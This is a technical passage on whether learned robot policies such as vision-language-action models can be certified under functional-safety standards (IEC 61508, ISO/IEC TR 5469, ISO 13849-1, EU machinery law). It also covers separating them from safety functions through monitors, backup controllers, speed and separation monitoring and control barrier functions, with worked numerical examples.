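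TR 5469, by contrast, describes many AI systems as deterministic once trained, with outputs that only seem probabilistic. The environment has so many possible states that nobody can ensure the system responds suitably to each one.

TR 5469 is right on the narrow question of determinism, under certain conditions. If two copies of the example VLA have the same frozen θ and the same constant *z*, run on identical hardware and software, and receive the same image, their outputs should match to the last bit, as they did in Conde and colleagues' replays. A mismatch would therefore indicate a hardware fault. A non-linear calculation need not involve randomness, although Omron contrasts deterministic linear methods with stochastic non-linear ones.

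The objection is stronger if each channel has its own camera, which a designer may want so that one dirty lens cannot disable both channels. The two images then differ slightly, and a sensitive network can produce very different outputs from them. Conventional monitors tolerate small differences between sensors, but a tolerance is hard to set for a VLA because two quite different motions may both be acceptable.

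Agreement between the channels would also prove little. If the policy misjudges an image, both copies make the same mistake and their outputs still match. Comparing them can detect random hardware failures in the computer, but not errors from training. Making a VLA fully deterministic would therefore bring an engineer little closer to showing that it is safe.

### Why a failure rate does not fit a policy error

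Omron's other argument is stronger. Functional safety assumes that the probability of failure stays constant during operation, whereas an AI system's error probability depends on how closely its current inputs resemble its training data.

Under a constant failure rate λ, a part still works after *t* hours with probability e^(−λ*t*), and a part that has survived is no more likely to fail in the next hour than a new one. Wear makes a contactor more likely to fail as it ages, but the assumption is close enough if engineers replace it in time. Suppose a contactor has a B10_D of 1,300,000 operations and switches 60 times an hour. After 21,667 hours, 10% of such contactors will have failed dangerously, and ISO 13849-1 limits their use to that period. The formula from the door-lock example gives a mean time to dangerous failure of 1,300,000 / (0.1 × 60) = 216,667 hours, or a rate of 4.6 × 10⁻⁶ per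 hour. At that constant rate, 9.5% would fail dangerously within 21,667 hours, which is close to 10%.

The approximation works because contactors fail one at a time, through small differences in material and use, and because a new one from the same box will almost certainly work. Policy errors are different. Let *E* be the set of observations to which the frozen VLA, with a constant *z*, responds with a dangerous motion. The policy makes an error every time an observation in *E* arrives, and at no other time. The average number of errors per hour is therefore:

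errors per hour = *N* × P(*o* ∈ *E*)

Here *N* is the number of observations per hour, and P(*o* ∈ *E*) is the share of them in *E*. Training determines *E*, but that share also depends on what happens in the plant.

Suppose the example VLA swings the arm too wide whenever oil on a part reflects the light in a certain way. If one part in 10,000 has such a film, the error occurs about once every 167 hours at 60 parts an hour. If a new supplier oils every part, it occurs 60 times an hour, even though the policy has not changed. Restarting the computer does not help, because the same part is still in front of the camera. Every other cell with the same version has the same problem as soon as the new parts arrive. Adding a second copy of the policy does not help either, because two identical copies that receive the same images would share 100% of their policy errors, whereas the ISO 13849-1 tables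 assume about 2% for hardware.

Engineers can still estimate an error rate for a particular distribution of inputs. TR 5469 describes putting a confidence interval on the maximum error, under the key assumption that the test data are similar enough to the production data. The estimate applies to one policy in one plant, and changing either can invalidate it.

Omron's argument also applies to ordinary software. A program with a bug fails every time it receives the triggering input, and PFH leaves out such systematic failures. The more important question is whether the techniques that IEC 61508-3, the software part of the standard, prescribes against systematic failures still work for a learned controller.

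### The missing specification

Most of those techniques compare the software with a statement of what it should do. Determinism is neither necessary nor sufficient for this kind of verification. If a table that listed one action for every possible image replaced the VLA, the controller would be deterministic and anyone could read any entry, but an assessor would have no way to tell whether an entry was right. By contrast, a communication program that waits a random time between 10 and 20 milliseconds before it resends a message is easy to verify, because its specification states the limits.

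The desired outcome of a learned policy is usually specified. In Cowling's task, the green ball had to be in the basket within 30 seconds, but this requirement didn't specify how the arm should move to get it there. Cowling classed 48 of the 1,340 attempts as failures because the arm had hit the basket, the table or a camera.

The training data fill the gap, and a model can learn behaviour from them that nobody intended. Each of Cowling's recordings began with a few seconds before the operator moved. Diffusion Policy models trained on these recordings failed to start moving in 106 of 110 attempts. After Cowling cut the idle opening from each recording (a median of 2.8 seconds), models trained in the same way failed to start in 15 of 150 attempts. According to Cowling, the simplest explanation is that the models had learned to stay still in the starting position.

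The data alone did not determine the behaviour either. Two other types of policy, trained on the same uncut recordings, started moving in all 610 of their attempts. The unintended behaviour here was only to stand still, but nothing in the training process makes unintended behaviour more likely to be harmless than dangerous.

### Which techniques stop working

TR 5469 lists five problems in verifying and validating AI. They are the lack of a prior specification, behaviours that engineers cannot separate, limited test coverage, unpredictability and drift. Its Annex A goes through the techniques in IEC 61508-3 one by one. The annex deals with AI elements that existing standards can handle, and it often distinguishes the code that runs any network from the model trained for a particular use:

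| Technique in IEC 61508-3 | Code that runs the network | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Tracing software requirements to system safety requirements | As for other software | Sometimes difficult, because the requirements are hard to define |
| Coding standards | Applicable | Very difficult |
| Inspection and walk-through | Applicable | Applicable to the code that describes the model, but less informative |
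| Structural test coverage | Applicable | The same, and tests may not cover the inputs adequately |
| Limits on module size and complexity | Applicable | Applicable, but complexity needs a new definition |
| Impact analysis of changes | Applicable | Applicable, with foreseeable triggers planned in advance |

The lack of a prior specification affects traceability most directly. In ordinary safety software, engineers link each requirement to the code that fulfils it and the test that checks it. They also trace backwards, from code to requirement, to find behaviour that nobody asked for. A reviewer of the scanner stop can point to the lines of code that cut the power and the requirement behind them. In a learned policy, as TR 5469 explains, the choice of training data replaces the specification, so there are no individual statements to trace. A backward trace should reveal behaviour such as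 staying still in the starting position, but Cowling found it by watching the arm.

How much of the specification is missing depends on the function. TR 5469 gives the example of a requirement to detect all pedestrians, where it is hard to define in advance every case, such as a person in a wheelchair. It also notes that existing standards for protective sensors break person detection down into requirements that engineers can trace, for example that a certain number of pixels or measurements must return a value within a tolerance. These requirements apply whether or not the software is learned. A network that detects people therefore has at least part of a specification, whereas a vision-language-action (VLA) model that loads parts has very little beyond the desired result.

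Code review of a learned controller loses its value because engineers cannot separate one behaviour from another. In conventional development, each hazard has its own countermeasure, and engineers try to keep the countermeasures from interfering so that they can check each one separately. A reviewer could approve every line of code that runs the example VLA without knowing where the arm will go, because that depends on θ, which has no separate part for each hazard. TR 5469 warns that adding demonstrations to correct one dangerous motion may weaken the measures against other risks.

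*Understanding the Impact of Geometric Foundation Models on Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) gives an example of such interference in a VLA that learned several simulated kitchen tasks together. Success at moving objects from the counter to the microwave peaked at 76% after 35 passes through the training data and fell to 40% after 50. Success at moving them to a cabinet was highest, at 65%, after 50 passes. The results often fluctuated widely between versions, so part of the fall may be noise. Still, a developer who tested only the cabinet task would have chosen the 50-pass version, which did much worse on the microwave task.

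Structural coverage measures how much of a program the tests have exercised, for example the share of its statements or branches. If a program has the rule "if the distance is below 800 mm, stop", one test on each side of the limit covers both branches, and each branch represents a decision that matters. A typical neural network has no such branches. It applies the same multiplications and additions to every image, so a single test image can execute every statement. The resulting 100% coverage shows almost nothing about how the policy behaves.

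A tester could instead record which of the network's units are active for each image, but 300 units that can each be on or off allow up to 2 × 10⁹⁰ combinations, far too many to test. Formal proof would make testing them all unnecessary, but TR 5469 describes such proof as hardly possible for a whole AI application.

A learned policy's unpredictability undermines another way of choosing tests. Engineers divide the inputs into classes that the program should treat alike, then test one member of each class and the values at its edges. For the 800 mm rule, tests at 400, 799 and 801 mm might be enough, because nothing in the program distinguishes 400 mm from 401 mm. But a VLA may produce different motions for two images that a person would put in the same class.

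Annex A of TR 5469 marks this technique as applicable to AI without reservation, which seems too generous. The report's main text says that small perturbations can greatly change a deep network's output, and it recommends checking whether results stay stable across inputs that a person would group together. The technique is still useful with that check, but the tester has to measure whether the members of a class behave alike rather than assume they do.

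A planned modification triggers impact analysis, but drift, the last of the five problems, can make a policy unsuitable even if nobody has modified it. In data drift, the inputs move away from the training data, for instance because the light changes with the seasons. In concept drift, the correct output for the same inputs changes. In TR 5469's example, a model determines whether an operator is far enough from a machine. If someone speeds up the machine, the same distance may no longer be safe, although the model's inputs look the same.

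Cowling's lighting tests show that an ordinary change can have a large effect. Five Diffusion Policy models, trained on the uncut recordings, started moving in 16 of 50 attempts when the light was as bright as during recording, but in 2 of 50 in the room's normal, dimmer light.

Annex A's remedy is to list in advance the events that should trigger a review. For the example cell, the list might include new lamps, a replacement camera and a new supplier of parts. Conventional sensors have environmental limits too, but the manufacturer of a safety scanner specifies how much dust and stray light the scanner can tolerate. The developer of a learned policy first has to find out which features of the surroundings affect the policy's behavior.

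## Do the standards allow machine learning inside a safety function?

The published machinery standards do not ban machine learning in safety functions, but they give engineers no complete way to assess it. The example cell avoids this problem because its scanner and safety controller run conventional software. But if the integrator replaced the scanner with a camera and a neural network that detects people, the network would be part of the protective stop and would have to meet PL d or SIL 2.

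### IEC 61508, second edition (2010)

IEC 61508-3 lists techniques for developing safety software and rates each one for each SIL. *Functional Safety and IEC 61508*, a university course text by Lundteigen, explains the ratings. A developer who omits a "highly recommended" technique has to explain why. A dash means that the standard makes no recommendation. "Not recommended" is strong advice against a technique, and a developer who still uses it should justify the choice.

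Artificial intelligence appears in only one row, in the table on software architecture. That row has a dash at SIL 1, according to *AI at work* (2021), and "not recommended" at every higher level, according to Analog Devices' *Functional Safety and Artificial Intelligence*. The camera network is at SIL 2, so the "not recommended" rating seems to apply to it.

However, the row's full title is "Artificial intelligence – fault correction". It concerns AI that corrects faults in a safety system, such as a program that compensates for a failing sensor, not a network that does the detecting. Analog Devices omits this qualification and presents the rating as a rule for AI in general. The blog post also quotes a more favourable passage from IEC 61508-7, which describes AI as an efficient support for supervisory actions in diverse channels.

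Lundteigen takes the stricter view that the 2010 edition of IEC 61508 does not permit AI, because a trained system can hardly achieve properties that IEC 61508-3 expects of safety software, such as a correct specification, simplicity and predictable behaviour. This reading seems too strong, since even "not recommended" leaves room for a justification. In practice, though, it is close to the truth, because the developer of a camera network at SIL 2 would have to replace many of the usual techniques and convince an assessor that the replacements are as good.

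*Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems* (2022) argues that selecting measures from a table by SIL can hardly work for machine learning. It proposes that developers instead argue, for each system, that their chosen measures are sufficient. *The Application of Artificial Intelligence in Functional Safety* (2024), guidance from the IET, a British engineering institution, likewise concludes that AI needs alternative safety arguments.

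### Classes and usage levels in TR 5469

ISO and IEC published TR 5469 in 2024 to help developers with this gap. As a technical report, it provides information but sets no requirements, so a manufacturer cannot claim conformity with it as with a standard. The Bureau of Indian Standards edition includes an example classification scheme that combines a technology class with a usage level.

The technology class depends on how far existing methods reach:

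- **Class I:** engineers can develop and review the technology under existing functional-safety standards.
- **Class II:** the existing standards are not enough, but engineers can identify additional requirements and methods that achieve the necessary risk reduction.
- **Class III:** the existing standards are not enough, and no known methods close the gap.

The class applies to each element rather than to a whole product. The C++ libraries that carry out a network's arithmetic can be class I, while the trained model that uses them is more likely class II or III. An element learned from data can also be class I. If an engineer fits a braking formula with two coefficients to 500 brake tests, a reviewer can still check the coefficients against physics, which nobody can do for the millions of parameters in a typical vision network.

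The usage level describes what the AI does. The examples in the right-hand column apply the levels to the example cell:

| Usage level | Role of the AI | Possible example |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | Part of a safety-related system, with automated decisions possible | A network that detects people and triggers the stop |
| A2 | Part of a safety-related system, without automated decisions | A network that helps diagnose faults in the scanner |
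| B1 | Used only in development, for a function that can make automated decisions | A tool that writes the stop logic |
| B2 | Used only in development, for a function that cannot make automated decisions | A tool that helps design a fault display |
| C | Outside the safety function, but able to affect it indirectly | A program that changes how often the worker steps in |
| D | Outside the safety function and unable to affect it, because of separation and control of its behaviour | A network on a separate computer that grades finished parts |

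The class and level together determine which methods are available:

| | Class I | Class II | Class III |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Levels A1 to C** | Existing standards | Existing risk-reduction concepts plus additional requirements | No suitable methods known in 2024 |
| **Level D** | Existing standards | Existing standards | Existing standards |

The additional requirements for class II vary by level and application, and TR 5469 leaves developers to work them out. At levels A1 to C, developers have to freeze a network before it goes into service.

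A policy may later leave Class III if someone finds suitable methods. At level D the class makes no difference, and even a policy that nobody can analyse is acceptable if it cannot affect any safety function.

### The three-stage realization principle

For class II technology, TR 5469 offers a procedure for finding the additional requirements. It divides an AI system into three stages: acquiring data, extracting knowledge from the data and from people (which includes training), and processing new inputs into outputs. Developers then do the following for each stage:

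1. They choose the properties that the stage should have, such as robustness.
2. They break each property down into specific topics.
3. They find methods that address each topic.
4. They set acceptance criteria for the results.

Finally, they combine the criteria into an overall argument that the remaining risk is acceptable by general standards, for instance that it is as low as reasonably practicable.

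For the camera network, one topic under robustness at the first stage might be dirt on the lens. A suitable method would be to photograph a person's leg through layers of dust of known thickness. The criterion might be that the network detects the leg in every test up to a stated thickness, and that beyond it the system stops the arm because the images are no longer clear enough.

Annex C suggests three grades of thoroughness for the data. Suppose the network's performance depends on three levels of light, four floor surfaces and five kinds of trousers, which gives 60 combinations. The lowest grade calls for some data on each major risk factor. The middle grade adds pair-wise coverage, in which every pair of values (such as dim light with a wet floor) appears at least once. Twenty well-chosen combinations are enough. The highest grade may extend this to every set of three values, which here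 means all 60 combinations. The annex does not link the grades to SILs, so a developer who needs SIL 2 still has to justify the choice of grade.

### A worked example: the warehouse vehicle

Annex B.3 of TR 5469 applies the scheme to a driverless vehicle that carries materials around a warehouse. The designers separate the vehicle's application software, which navigates and receives tasks by radio, from its safety functions: emergency stop, protective stop, speed limitation and muting (temporary suspension of a protective device). Only the protective stop uses machine learning.

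Cameras around the vehicle send images to a neural network, which estimates the distance to whatever each pixel shows. Conventional software turns this depth image into a three-dimensional view and checks whether anything is too close. If so, it sends a stop signal to the motor. The annex classifies only the network and its depth image, since existing standards cover the rest. The usage level is A1 because the network is part of a safety function that acts automatically.

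To find the technology class, the annex lists properties the network should have and marks the stages where each one matters, in a table with twelve combinations of property and stage. The annex works through one combination, verifiability at the output stage, and suggests measuring performance on single pixels, whole images, sequences of images and complete datasets.

These measures can give different results. Suppose a leg fills 500 of the 50,000 pixels in an image. A network that misses the leg but estimates the distance perfectly at every other pixel gets 99% of the pixels right, and the vehicle may still hit the person. The vehicle may stop in time if the network misses the leg in one image and finds it in the next, a tenth of a second later, but it may not if the network misses the leg in 20 images in a row.

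The annex rates the network as class II because the same analysis identifies suitable methods for every property. This is a fairly weak basis, since the example contains no error limits, test results or claimed PL, and finding a method for each property does not show that the methods together reduce the risk enough. The standard for such vehicles, ISO 3691-4, requires PL d for detecting people, and a manufacturer would still have to work out what that means for a depth network.

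Still, class II is plausible here because the network's task has a correct answer. For example, a tester can independently measure the distance from the camera to a box and compare it with the network's estimate.

### How to classify the VLA

The VLA in the example cell seems to fall under usage level C of TR 5469. It is neither part of a safety function nor a development tool, which leaves levels C and D. TR 5469's example of level C is an AI technique that raises or lowers the demand rate of a safety system, and the VLA raises that rate whenever it drops a part and the worker has to step in.

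An integrator could argue for level D because the stop signal does not pass through the VLA and the VLA cannot change the scanner's settings. If the integrator sized the zone for the arm's longest stopping time and assumed from the start that people would enter it often, a clumsier policy would not undermine the design.

That argument fails if the design depends on a low demand rate. ISO 13849-1 normally requires a category 2 circuit to test itself at least 100 times as often as demands occur. A test every 36 seconds is enough for one visit an hour, but a visit every ten minutes requires a test every 6 seconds. If a VLA starts to drop more parts and people have to visit more often, it could therefore take the scanner stop outside its design limits, even though the two aren't connected.

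If the VLA is at level C, its technology class matters, and assessors could reasonably disagree about it. The case for class II is that the safety function relies on the VLA only to limit how often the worker steps in, which the integrator can measure. For example, if the design allows four visits an hour and a 500-hour trial includes 520 visits, the average is about one an hour, well within the limit.

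The case for class III is that no known method predicts how the VLA will respond to inputs unlike those in the trial, such as a new supplier's oily parts. An alarm that halts production after the fourth visit in an hour would address much of this objection, but the integrator would then be relying on the alarm rather than the VLA.

The class also depends on what the assessor expects the policy to do. If the cell had no scanner and relied on the VLA to keep the arm away from people, the VLA would be at level A1. It would have to avoid dangerous motion in every situation, and nobody knows how to show that it does, so it would be class III. TR 5469 offers no route for a class III component at level A1. A cell builder therefore has good reason to aim for level D, where the dispute over the class no longer matters.

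### IEC 61508, third edition, and TS 22440

The draft third edition of IEC 61508 uses TR 5469's classes. The 2025 draft of Part 1, which the British standards body BSI published for comment as *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems*, applies to class I software. It applies to class II software only in combination with additional requirements in ISO/IEC TS 22440, a set of documents still in development. The provision that sets this scope does not mention class III software.

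According to a note in the draft, the SIL concept can apply to the hardware that runs software of any class, including class III. A supplier could therefore offer a computer for neural networks with a valid SIL 2 claim that covers only the hardware, and buyers could easily assume that it also covers the network.

The draft of Part 3, on software, differs slightly from Part 1. The version BSI published lists classes I, II and III together, in a sentence that seems to be missing words, and does not make class II depend on TS 22440. Taken literally, it would bring class III software into the standard even though no suitable methods exist. Part 1's wording more likely reflects the committee's intention, because it agrees with TR 5469.

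The final vote on the new edition has closed, but IEC has not yet published it. The 61508 Association's *Standards Development* gives early 2027 as the expected date, and the 2010 edition applies until then. IEC's (2026) summary of the final Part 1 mentions a clarification of the scope on "artificial intelligence" and software technology classes, which suggests that the final text keeps the classes. The summary does not mention the condition for class II, so it is uncertain whether that remains. IEC's list of changes to Part 3 does not mention AI. The "data driven systems" it mentions are, in IEC 61508, conventional programs that engineers configure with data.

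TS 22440 is a technical specification, which, unlike a technical report, can set requirements. Part 1 contains the requirements, Part 2 guidance and Part 3 worked examples. According to BSI, a joint working group of AI and functional-safety specialists is writing it. All three parts appear to be unpublished. DIN's *Artificial intelligence* lists the German adoption of Part 1 as a project, and the Serbian standards institute's catalogue shows that Part 3 was still a committee draft when comments closed on 11 April 2026.

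If IEC publishes the new edition first and keeps the condition for class II, the developer of a camera network will need to meet requirements that are not yet final. An assessor could work from a draft, but the developer might then have to repeat part of the work.

### The machinery standards

ISO 10218:2025, ISO 13849-1:2023 and IEC 62061 have no requirements specific to learned software. *AI at work* traces the last two back to IEC 61508, which was written without learning systems in mind. A recent amendment to IEC 62061 is unlikely to add any such requirements, since it is only four pages long (IEC, 2025). An integrator could in principle use a learned camera network in a PL d safety function, but the network would still have to meet the general software requirements, which begin with a specification of the safety software and end with tests against it.

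One machinery document, the short technical report ISO/TR 22100-5 (ISO, 2021), does cover machine learning. It explains how to include learned functions in an ordinary risk assessment. In one example, a packaging robot works out how to load goods of varying sizes onto a pallet. The learning adds no hazard in this case because the size and weight of the load have fixed limits.

The report covers only machine learning designed to act within specific limits, and it excludes AI in safety-related sensors and other safety-related parts of control systems. It could therefore help with the VLA, as long as something keeps the arm within limits, but not with the camera network.

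### The EU Machinery Regulation

The Machinery Regulation, which replaces the Machinery Directive in January 2027, addresses learned safety functions. Part A of its Annex I lists products that need an outside assessment, including safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches" that ensure safety functions. The list also includes machines with built-in systems of this kind, if nobody has placed the system on the market separately. In that case, the outside assessment covers only the system.

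Manufacturers of these products cannot declare conformity on their own, even after following every relevant standard. A notified body, an organisation authorised by a member state, must examine a sample of the design, approve the manufacturer's full quality system or check each unit. Without a harmonised standard for learned safety functions, the notified body has to judge the product directly against the regulation's general requirements. TR 5469 can inform that judgement but has no legal weight.

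The regulation also prohibits control systems with self-evolving behaviour and some autonomy from making the machine act outside its defined task and movement space, and it requires that the machine can be corrected at all times. Software-based safety systems must record data on their safety-related decisions, and the manufacturer must ensure the data remain available for a year.

The regulation does not define "self-evolving", so it is unclear whether the term covers a network whose parameters the manufacturer freezes before sale. It clearly covers a camera network that adjusts its parameters every night. The ordinary meaning of the word suggests that a frozen network is not covered, because its behaviour no longer evolves. The rules on risk assessment support this reading, since they require manufacturers to consider how a product's behaviour is intended to evolve after it goes on the market.

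The rule's purpose supports a broader reading. The regulation's preamble justifies outside assessment by features such as dependence on data and opacity, and freezing a network removes neither. The narrow reading would also have an odd result if a manufacturer retrained its network every three weeks and delivered each version frozen, because no version would count as self-evolving even though the network's behaviour kept changing.

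The narrow reading fits the wording better, but relying on it is a considerable risk for a manufacturer, because an authority that disagrees could treat the product as lacking a mandatory assessment. It also fits poorly with TR 5469, which accepts frozen networks inside a safety function but not networks that keep learning in service. Under the narrow reading, the regulation most clearly covers the networks that keep learning, while the frozen ones might not need the outside assessment.

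The VLA in the example cell does not ensure a safety function, so it does not trigger the outside assessment under either reading. The rule about task and movement space could still apply if the VLA kept learning during production.

### The AI Act

The EU's AI Act separately classifies some AI systems as high-risk. An AI system in a product is high-risk if it is a safety component, or is itself the product, under one of the product laws the Act lists, and if that law requires a third-party assessment. As adopted in 2024, the Act listed machinery law, so a self-evolving safety component would have had to meet both sets of rules, with the AI Act adding duties on training data, record-keeping and human oversight. A frozen network is still an AI system under the Act, but whether it was high-risk would have depended on the same disputed term in the Machinery Regulation.

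In May 2026, negotiators for the European Parliament and the Council agreed to end this overlap by removing machinery from the AI Act's direct application. Under the agreement, the Commission is to add AI requirements to the Machinery Regulation through delegated acts, which are detailed rules that the law empowers it to adopt. The manufacturer of a learned protective stop would then have one main law to follow, but would have to start designing the stop before knowing all the AI requirements.

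## Can the learned policy be kept outside the safety functions?

In most cells, the learned policy can be kept outside the safety functions. The policy moves the robot, and a separate system of conventional hardware and software limits or stops that motion. In the example cell, the scanner triggers a stop regardless of what the VLA commands. An assessor can therefore concentrate on the scanner, the safety controller and the stopping circuit, and assume that the VLA could command any motion.

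IEC 61508 has allowed for this arrangement from the start, since ordinary controllers also make mistakes that a safety system has to catch. The text that IEC (1997) prepared for the first edition of Part 1 sets four conditions for leaving a controller outside the safety-related system:

- The designer has data to support the dangerous failure rate claimed for the controller, from operating experience in a similar application, a recognised reliability analysis or an industry database.
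- The claimed rate is no lower than 10⁻⁵ dangerous failures per hour.
- The designer has worked out every reasonably foreseeable way in which the controller could fail dangerously, and has specified the safety requirements accordingly.
- The controller is separate from the safety functions and independent of them.

A 2005 IEC summary, reproduced in Omron's *Do Control Systems That Place Demands On A Safety-Related System*, gives the same limit of 10⁻⁵. So does *Control systems*, guidance for chemical plants from HSE, Britain's workplace safety regulator.

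This limit caps the credit that a designer can take for the controller and doesn't require the controller to achieve that rate. SIL 1 begins at this rate, so a designer who claims a lower one must develop the controller as a safety-related system. The designer is free to assume a much higher rate. The integrator of the example cell could assume one dangerous motion an hour, or one a second, provided that the safety functions can cope with it. Assuming a high rate is also the practical choice for a VLA, because experience with one version is weak evidence of how the next will behave.

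The third condition is harder to meet. An engineer can list the ways a valve controller might fail, but a VLA can fail by making any motion the arm can perform, with any object the gripper can hold.

Keeping the safety functions independent also means protecting their settings. If the VLA's computer could write to the safety controller's settings, a fault in that computer might shrink the scanned zone. *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics* (Hartmann, Hamříková and colleagues, 2026) reports that Part 2 of ISO 10218 now requires checksums for such settings and protection against unauthorised changes.

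### Switching to a backup controller

TR 5469 advises developers to build a system that tolerates AI failures rather than only improve the AI. In one of its designs, a monitor transfers control to a conventional backup when it detects a problem with the AI. The backup can be a simpler controller or just a power cut, though cutting the power doesn't make a robot safe if it falls over when it stops.

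The monitor has to switch to the backup while the backup can still succeed. Suppose the example arm moves at 1 m/s towards the door of the machine it loads. It travels 0.1 m before the brakes engage and another 0.2 m while braking, so it needs 0.3 m to stop. If the monitor switches to the backup 0.25 m from the door, the arm hits the door even though the monitor detected the problem correctly. *Towards Trustworthy Physical Intelligence* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a "simplex" architecture that switches to the backup when the robot nears the edge of the region from which the backup can recover.

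TR 5469 discusses three things that a monitor can watch:

- **Inputs.** The monitor checks whether the current images resemble the training data. Simple limits on each value are unlikely to reveal gaps in the training data when an image contains hundreds of thousands of values.
- **Outputs.** The monitor compares the commands with a known boundary or with a second model. This can catch a bad command whatever caused it.
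- **The network's internal state.** The monitor uses activation strengths or an estimate of uncertainty. Networks are often confident when they are wrong, so a low uncertainty proves little.

False alarms are a serious problem for the first and last of these. Yang and colleagues describe a standard way to set an alarm threshold, called conformal prediction. The developer scores how unusual each of *n* calibration examples is, sorts the scores, and uses the one at position (*n* + 1)(1 − ε), rounded up, as the threshold. If a new example comes from the same conditions, the probability that its score exceeds the threshold is at most about ε.

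With 999 examples and ε = 1%, the threshold is the 990th score. The example VLA processes 36,000 observations an hour, so the monitor could raise 360 false alarms an hour in ordinary production. Reducing that to one an hour would require ε = 1/36,000 and at least 35,999 calibration examples. Successive camera images are also nearly identical, which breaks the assumption behind the method. Yang and colleagues also point out that the guarantee concerns unusual scores, not unsafe behaviour. A dangerous motion in response to an ordinary image would therefore raise no alarm.

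TR 5469 allows the monitor to use AI if the designer can justify its independence from the policy it monitors. An integrator who relies on such a monitor to protect people has put a learned component back into a safety function. The same applies to another TR 5469 design, in which several networks vote on the output. TR 5469 suggests making the networks differ in their training data, sensors and development teams, but it offers no agreed measure of how much difference is enough.

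### Limiting the policy's commands

A supervisor can also leave the policy in control and restrict what it may do. In the simplest version, conventional software allows each command to vary only between a lower and an upper limit:

*u* = min(max(*a*, *u*ₘᵢₙ), *u*ₘₐₓ)

Here *a* is the policy's action and *u* is the command that reaches the arm. If the limit is 1.0 m/s and the VLA outputs 1.4 m/s, the arm moves at 1.0 m/s. An output of 0.6 m/s passes unchanged.

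Integrators can use existing safety functions for this. Hartmann and colleagues list monitored speed and monitored standstill among the functions that the 2025 edition of Part 2 defines, along with rules for limiting the space in which the robot can move. A monitored speed function typically stops the arm if it goes too fast. It is therefore sensible to have ordinary software clip the commands slightly below the limit, and to let the safety function stop the arm if the clipping fails. Only the safety function needs a PL. Without the clipping, a VLA that issued 10 actions per second and exceeded the limit in one out of 10,000 would stop the cell 3.6 times an hour.

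TR 5469 points out two weaknesses of simple limits. Very tight limits can force the AI to behave like the limiter, so the cell gets no benefit from the learned policy. Fixed limits also suit systems that respond instantly, but an arm has momentum. A limit of 1 m/s may be safe in the middle of the cell but too high 10 cm from the machine door. An arm that brakes at 2.5 m/s² can stop within that distance only if it is moving at about 0.7 m/s or less, even if the brakes engage at once. The limit therefore has to depend on where the arm is and how fast it is moving.

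### Speed and separation monitoring

Speed and separation monitoring applies this idea to the distance between the robot and a person, which must never fall below the protective separation distance, *S*ₚ. Yang and colleagues give the formula:

*S*ₚ = *S*ₕ + *S*ᵣ + *S*ₛ + *C* + *Z*

Suppose the example cell used this method in place of its simple stop. The arm moves at *v*ᵣ = 1.0 m/s. The system takes *T*ᵣ = 0.1 s to react, then the arm brakes at *b* = 2.5 m/s² and stops after another *T*ₛ = 0.4 s. The person walks towards the arm at *v*ₕ = 1.6 m/s.

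| Term | Meaning | Example cell |
|---|---|---|
| *S*ₕ = *v*ₕ(*T*ᵣ + *T*ₛ) | The person's approach until the arm stands still | 1.6 × 0.5 = 0.8 m |
| *S*ᵣ = *v*ᵣ*T*ᵣ | The arm's travel before braking | 1.0 × 0.1 = 0.1 m |
| *S*ₛ = *v*ᵣ² / (2*b*) | The arm's travel while braking | 1.0 / 5.0 = 0.2 m |
| *C* | How far a body part can intrude before the sensor detects it | 0.2 m |
| *Z* | Uncertainty in the positions of the person and the arm | 0.1 m |
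| *S*ₚ | Protective separation distance | 1.4 m |

The person's own movement accounts for more than half of the total. A better brake would still help, because it would shorten both the arm's braking distance and the time the person keeps walking.

The formula can also give the highest speed allowed at a measured distance *S*. In a slightly different notation from that of *Reactive and Safety-Aware Path Replanning for Collaborative Applications* (2025), it becomes:

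*v*ₘₐₓ = √(*v*ₕ² + (*bT*ᵣ)² + 2*b*(*S* − *C* − *Z*)) − *bT*ᵣ − *v*ₕ

| Distance between person and arm | Highest speed of the example arm |
|---|---|
| 0.46 m | 0 |
| 0.66 m | 0.25 m/s |
| 0.88 m | 0.5 m/s |
| 1.40 m | 1.0 m/s |
| 2.74 m | 2.0 m/s |

Real cells often use a simpler rule. In *Data-Driven Configuration of Protective Separation Zones in Collaborative Robot Cells* (2026), a laser scanner monitors an inner protective field, where the robot stops, and an outer warning field, where its speed rises linearly with distance from zero to normal. If the example arm's speed rose linearly from zero at 0.46 m to 1.0 m/s at 1.40 m, the arm would move at 0.45 m/s at 0.88 m. This is slightly below the 0.5 m/s allowed, so the simpler rule makes the arm a little slower without making it less safe.

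The result depends heavily on the assumptions. *Distributed Virtual Model Control for Scalable Human-Robot Collaboration in Shared Workspace* (2026) uses the same formula and gets 0.35 m, a quarter of the distance for the example cell. Its robot moves at only 0.3 m/s, which does reduce risk, but the paper also assumes that a person approaches at no more than 0.8 m/s because the workspace is small. ISO 13855 uses 2.0 m/s for a reaching hand, as Ding and colleagues note, and that value would increase the distance to 0.63 m. An assessor should therefore check the basis for the approach speed before the rest of the calculation.

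Keeping the VLA out of the safety function also shortens the distance. Yang and colleagues stress that if the stop depends on the model, the model's computing time becomes part of *T*ᵣ. Each additional 0.1 s would let the person and the arm come 0.26 m closer before braking starts. In the example cell, the stop does not depend on the VLA, so a slow VLA delays only production.

### Control barrier functions

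A control barrier function extends the same approach to other limits, such as walls, joint angles or several people at once. The designer chooses a function *h*(*x*) of the robot's state *x* (its position and speed, for example) that is zero or positive when the state is safe and negative when it is not. The filter then allows only commands that satisfy

d*h*/d*t* ≥ −γ*h*(*x*)

where γ is a positive number. Far from the boundary, *h* is large and the robot may approach quickly. As *h* shrinks, so does the permitted speed of approach. At *h* = 0 the condition becomes d*h*/d*t* ≥ 0, so the state cannot cross into the unsafe region.

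The filter changes the policy's action *a* as little as it can. If the robot's state changes according to d*x*/d*t* = *f*(*x*) + *g*(*x*)*u*, the filter solves this problem at every control step:

minimise ‖*u* − *a*‖² subject to ∇*h*(*x*) · (*f*(*x*) + *g*(*x*)*u*) ≥ −γ*h*(*x*)

The filter leaves an action unchanged if the action already satisfies the condition. In a one-dimensional example, let *h* be the arm's distance from the machine door and *u* its speed towards the door. Then d*h*/d*t* = −*u*, and the condition becomes *u* ≤ γ*h*. With γ = 2 per second, an arm 0.3 m from the door may move towards it at up to 0.6 m/s. If the VLA commands 1.0 m/s, the filter reduces the speed to 0.6 m/s, but a command of 0.4 m/s passes unchanged.

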